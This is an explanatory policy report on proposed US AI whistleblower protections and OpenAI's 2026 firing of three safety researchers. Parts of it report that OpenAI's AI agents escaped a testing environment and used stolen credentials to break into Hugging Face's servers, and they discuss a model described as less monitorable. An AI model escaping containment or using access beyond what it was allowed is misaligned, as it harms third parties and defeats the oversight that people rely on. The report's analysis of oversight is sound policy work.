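Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, urging HELP chair Bill Cassidy to back the bill. The bill did not advance, and Legisletter found in June 2026 that only one of the HELP Committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it.

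On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections nearly identical to those in Grassley's bill and say it gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 that senators submitted that day, with the note "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, this means the amendment is available for a later vote, not that senators rejected it.

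The Senate appears not to have voted on the amendment. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's defence bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. Negotiators from the two houses could still add the protections to the final bill, but filing an amendment does not oblige them to.

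The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues credit it "to an extent" with the basic features of a good law, such as the reasonable belief standard and protection for reports made inside and outside the company, but they consider Grassley's bill stronger. The Act appears to be the draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had written to Altman with Elizabeth Warren in 2024. The draft in Roll Call's article would override state AI laws for three years. If that included SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees in California would exchange an existing protection for a new federal one, and whether they were better off would depend on the final wording.

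In September 2026 senators were also negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) names the negotiators as Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Klobuchar. They had not published any text, so it was unclear whether the bill would protect employees. That month Coons and Schatz, both sponsors of Grassley's bill, joined two Republicans in a separate proposal to make certain AI companies disclose more (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would oversee compliance.

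Either bill would make Grassley's more useful, because an employee could report a breach of the new rules without relying on the danger test.

### Blumenthal's record since 2025

Blumenthal has not sponsored Grassley's bill. BillTrack50, another legislation tracker, listed seven sponsors in May 2026: Grassley, the five original co-sponsors and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Legisletter listed the same number a month later. Only Grassley and Coons sponsored the defence bill amendment. Senators often vote for bills they have not sponsored, and Blumenthal had agreed with Toner about the gap in the law, so his absence is not evidence that he opposes the protections. Still, Hawley, his main partner on AI legislation, was an original co-sponsor of the bill.

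Blumenthal's main AI safety bill since the hearing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley introduced in 2025. His press release *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) describes a Department of Energy programme that would require developers of advanced AI to submit information before deploying a system. The department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. The release's summary of the bill mentions "labor protections" among the subjects the programme would track, but it describes no protection for employees who report their own company. At most, the bill would help them indirectly, by giving them a federal violation to report if a developer withheld the required information.

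Blumenthal (2026) cited the bill in a letter to Altman on September 9, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. He objected that OpenAI had reportedly given two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, data on only one week of the agents' activity. He also objected that OpenAI had then released GPT-6 Astra, a model the company described as "less monitorable". He called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" of the kind his bill would require.

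None of Blumenthal's seven numbered questions concerned whistleblower protection. He did not ask whether employees had raised the problem internally, whether they were free to take it to the government, or whether anyone had suffered for doing so. The closest question was whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendations from its safety and security committee.

Yet he relied partly on what people inside OpenAI had said. He quoted a staff member's remark, reported by Time, that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked Altman for a full list of these incidents. He cited a post on X by Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, for OpenAI's admission about Astra. Grassley's bill would not protect an employee who made such remarks to a reporter or on social media. It also would not clearly protect METR's and Redwood's researchers if OpenAI punished them for what they found.

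The letter also shows a weakness of relying on audits alone. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had decided how much the auditors could see. An employee who had watched the agents during the other weeks could have told a Senate committee what was missing, if it was safe to.

On October 9, 2026, as a film about Frances Haugen opened in cinemas, Trahan and two other House members introduced another bill, the FTC Whistleblower Act. According to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), it would protect current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the FTC, and create incentives for them to come forward. The bill might cover an employee who reported that an AI company had lied to customers about its safety testing, but probably not one who reported poor testing that the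 company had described truthfully. Blumenthal worked closely with Haugen in 2021 and would be a natural sponsor in the Senate, but it is not clear whether he will sponsor it.

### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so Grassley and Blumenthal will each have to reintroduce theirs. The defence bill is probably the last chance to pass the whistleblower protections before then.

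Grassley will lose the Judiciary Committee chair, which gave him a prominent platform for his bill. But the bill's chances should not depend on which party has the majority, because four of its seven sponsors were Democrats and it had to pass through the labour committee, which will also get a Democratic chair.

Blumenthal could gain more from the change. As a member of the majority, he could chair a subcommittee again, call hearings and choose most of the witnesses. He could also add whistleblower protection to the Risk Evaluation Act when he reintroduces it, using Grassley's text as a model. Any such bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

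## The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak about three weeks after Blumenthal cited his post on X in a September letter to Altman. It fired two of his colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the same week. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, 2026, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

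OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information. According to press reports, they had shared it with an outside AI safety group. American whistleblower law mostly does not cover disclosures to such groups.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other outside group that OpenAI had let examine the hack. Press reports differ on what the company thought had leaked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions model designs. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the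 information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would a careful person discussing security with a colleague at another organisation.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its information policies, but did not say what the violations were. On October 9 it said on X that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, according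 to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI had reason to worry about security that autumn. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The company did not link the three researchers to that case in its statements, but an employer in that position could be expected to take unexplained contacts with outsiders seriously.

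### The researchers' account

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter gives a separate explanation for each researcher.

Korbak said on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with the evaluator METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation as it went on, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

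Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety staff read it to catch misbehaviour. If a new design moves the reasoning out of readable text, staff can no longer check it this way. The letter says Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

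Wang's explanation concerns an executive's email, not outside groups. She had permission to access the email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, in an inbox that mixed the executive's mail with her own, and says she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, which they said had damaged their work. Constantin reports their broader claim that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. The letter is more guarded, saying that "at no point do we believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

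Both sides could be partly right. Balesni may have removed everything he thought sensitive but left in something OpenAI wanted to keep secret. Korbak may have followed the rules as he understood them while his managers understood them differently. The written policies and any permissions the researchers had would settle much of this, but OpenAI has not published them.

Their warning about fear among staff doesn't depend on who is right. If employees cannot tell which conduct got three colleagues fired, the safe course is to avoid outside researchers altogether. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could explain its rules without discussing the three. The letter asks it to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. It also asks OpenAI to honour Altman's public commitment of September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing access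 similar to an employee's, and not to use the firings as a pretext for ending its work with METR.

### The letter from twenty House Democrats

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was already in a dispute with OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. According to his office, he had called the company's answer to his first letter "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released its agents' logs. When news of the firings broke, he wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

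On October 29 he and nineteen other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place.

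The letter describes another warning that may matter more for the design of whistleblower law. Months before the hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from the New York Times and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its August 31 reply to Casar.

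They set a deadline of November 13. OpenAI appears to have made no public reply.

### How the case fares under Grassley's bill

Grassley's bill would protect reports of a breach of federal law, a security lapse or a substantial and specific danger. The public does not know what the researchers told outsiders, but their areas of work suggest what they might have reported.

Information about the Hugging Face hack would have a good chance of qualifying. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers. A person who did that could be committing a federal crime. Courts may disagree about whether a company breaks the law when its software does this without instructions, but a worker would need only a reasonable belief that it had. The danger was also specific, since the harm had already happened.

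A warning that models in general are becoming harder to monitor is less certain to qualify, because a court might find the danger too speculative. A report about Astra would be stronger, because OpenAI had already said that model was harder to monitor and Korbak had worked on finding out why.

The bill does not protect an employee for opening an executive's email. Wang would have to show that she had separately reported a danger or violation, and that the email was a pretext for firing her or at most part of the reason.

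The choice of recipient is a bigger obstacle than the subject. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with suitable authority inside the company, and Greenblatt was none of these. Korbak has a better argument about METR because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so he could say METR was acting for the company. But a court would have to treat an independent auditor as part of the company it was auditing, and little in the bill supports doing so.

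Existing law has the same limit. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote in comments quoted by Nolan that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and that California's protection does not cover disclosures to private third parties or the press. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three, because he did not know what they had shared.

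If the bill doesn't protect the conversations with outsiders, OpenAI could admit that it fired Korbak for talking to METR and still not violate the bill. The rules of proof would help only an employee who had also made a protected report. Balesni might have made one, since he says he discussed his work with board members and executives. If he told them of a specific danger and this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

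That would at least force OpenAI to be specific, because a general reference to trust would not be enough. Balesni's lawyers could also ask how it had treated other employees who used Signal with outside researchers. But OpenAI could win without proving that he had leaked a secret if it showed that it sincerely believed he had broken its rules, and that it fired people for such breaches whether or not they had raised concerns.

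The two employees who complained about monitoring before the hack would have a much stronger case under the bill. They reported a specific failure to executives who had the authority to fix it. OpenAI could not lawfully punish them for that if they reasonably believed the danger was serious. But the bill would not make executives act on such a warning. These executives reportedly put the shipping schedule first, and the hack followed.

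### Whether the law should protect talks with outside safety groups

The June 2024 letter had asked for a channel to an independent expert organisation, a recipient that Grassley's bill leaves out.

The best argument for including it is that such groups often know more about the problem than anyone in government. They could be the informed listeners Saunders had asked for at the hearing. An employee who suspects that a test was inadequate may want to ask a specialist before accusing the company. A law that protects only the accusation encourages employees either to report too early or to say nothing.

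Outside audits also depend on these conversations. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of access after the hack, and auditors with so little time need employees who will tell them where to look. Employees who fear being fired for saying too much will probably withhold information the auditors need.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. The blogger thezvi argued at the time, in *OpenAI #8*, that firing people for discussing non-confidential facts about safety with outside colleagues would be indefensible. Few would disagree, but cases are harder to judge when an employee shares information they think is harmless and the company considers it secret.

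Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and there are good reasons to agree with him. Anyone can found an organisation and call it a safety group. Private researchers do not have an official's legal duties of secrecy, and may later work for a competitor. Details of a model's design could be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government, even if the employee shared them only to explain a risk. Grassley's bill treats the theft of advanced AI as a danger worth reporting, so it would be odd for it to protect every unsupervised transfer of technical information. An employee who would be protected when going to Congress also has less need to go elsewhere.

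These objections are convincing against a general right to tell any safety group anything. They are weaker against a narrow rule that protects employees who speak about an evaluation to an evaluator the company has engaged and bound to confidentiality. Gitau and colleagues have proposed protecting evaluators who work under written agreements, and this rule would extend their proposal to the employees who talk to those evaluators.

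Such a rule could have covered Korbak's work with METR, depending on what he said and what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed. It would probably not have covered private Signal chats with Greenblatt, unless they were part of Redwood's own examination of the hack. Its main weakness is that a company could avoid it by inviting no evaluators or by defining their task very narrowly. Mandatory audits like those Blumenthal has called for would make that harder.

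### Jacob Coxon and Blumenthal's response

On September 8, three weeks before news of the firings, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and said publicly that AI companies "are gambling with our lives", according to Hajdari (2026) in *A gamble with our lives*. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that neither was acting responsibly, PBS reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

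The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) says Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward as the city considered a package of AI bills. Blumenthal had no role in the council. Grassley's bill does not list city councils among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it might not protect a current employee who accepted Menin's invitation.

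Blumenthal appears to have made no public statement about the firings or about Coxon's resignation. The nearest thing to a response is a letter that he and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders before the firings. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter a week after Coxon resigned. The senators pressed for a vote on their AI evaluation bill, citing the recent hacks by AI agents, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

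In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about doubts that future models could be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators who responded. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Chris Van Hollen and Brian Schatz demanded that Congress act without delay. Blumenthal was not among the four, and none of the quoted statements called for protecting the insiders.
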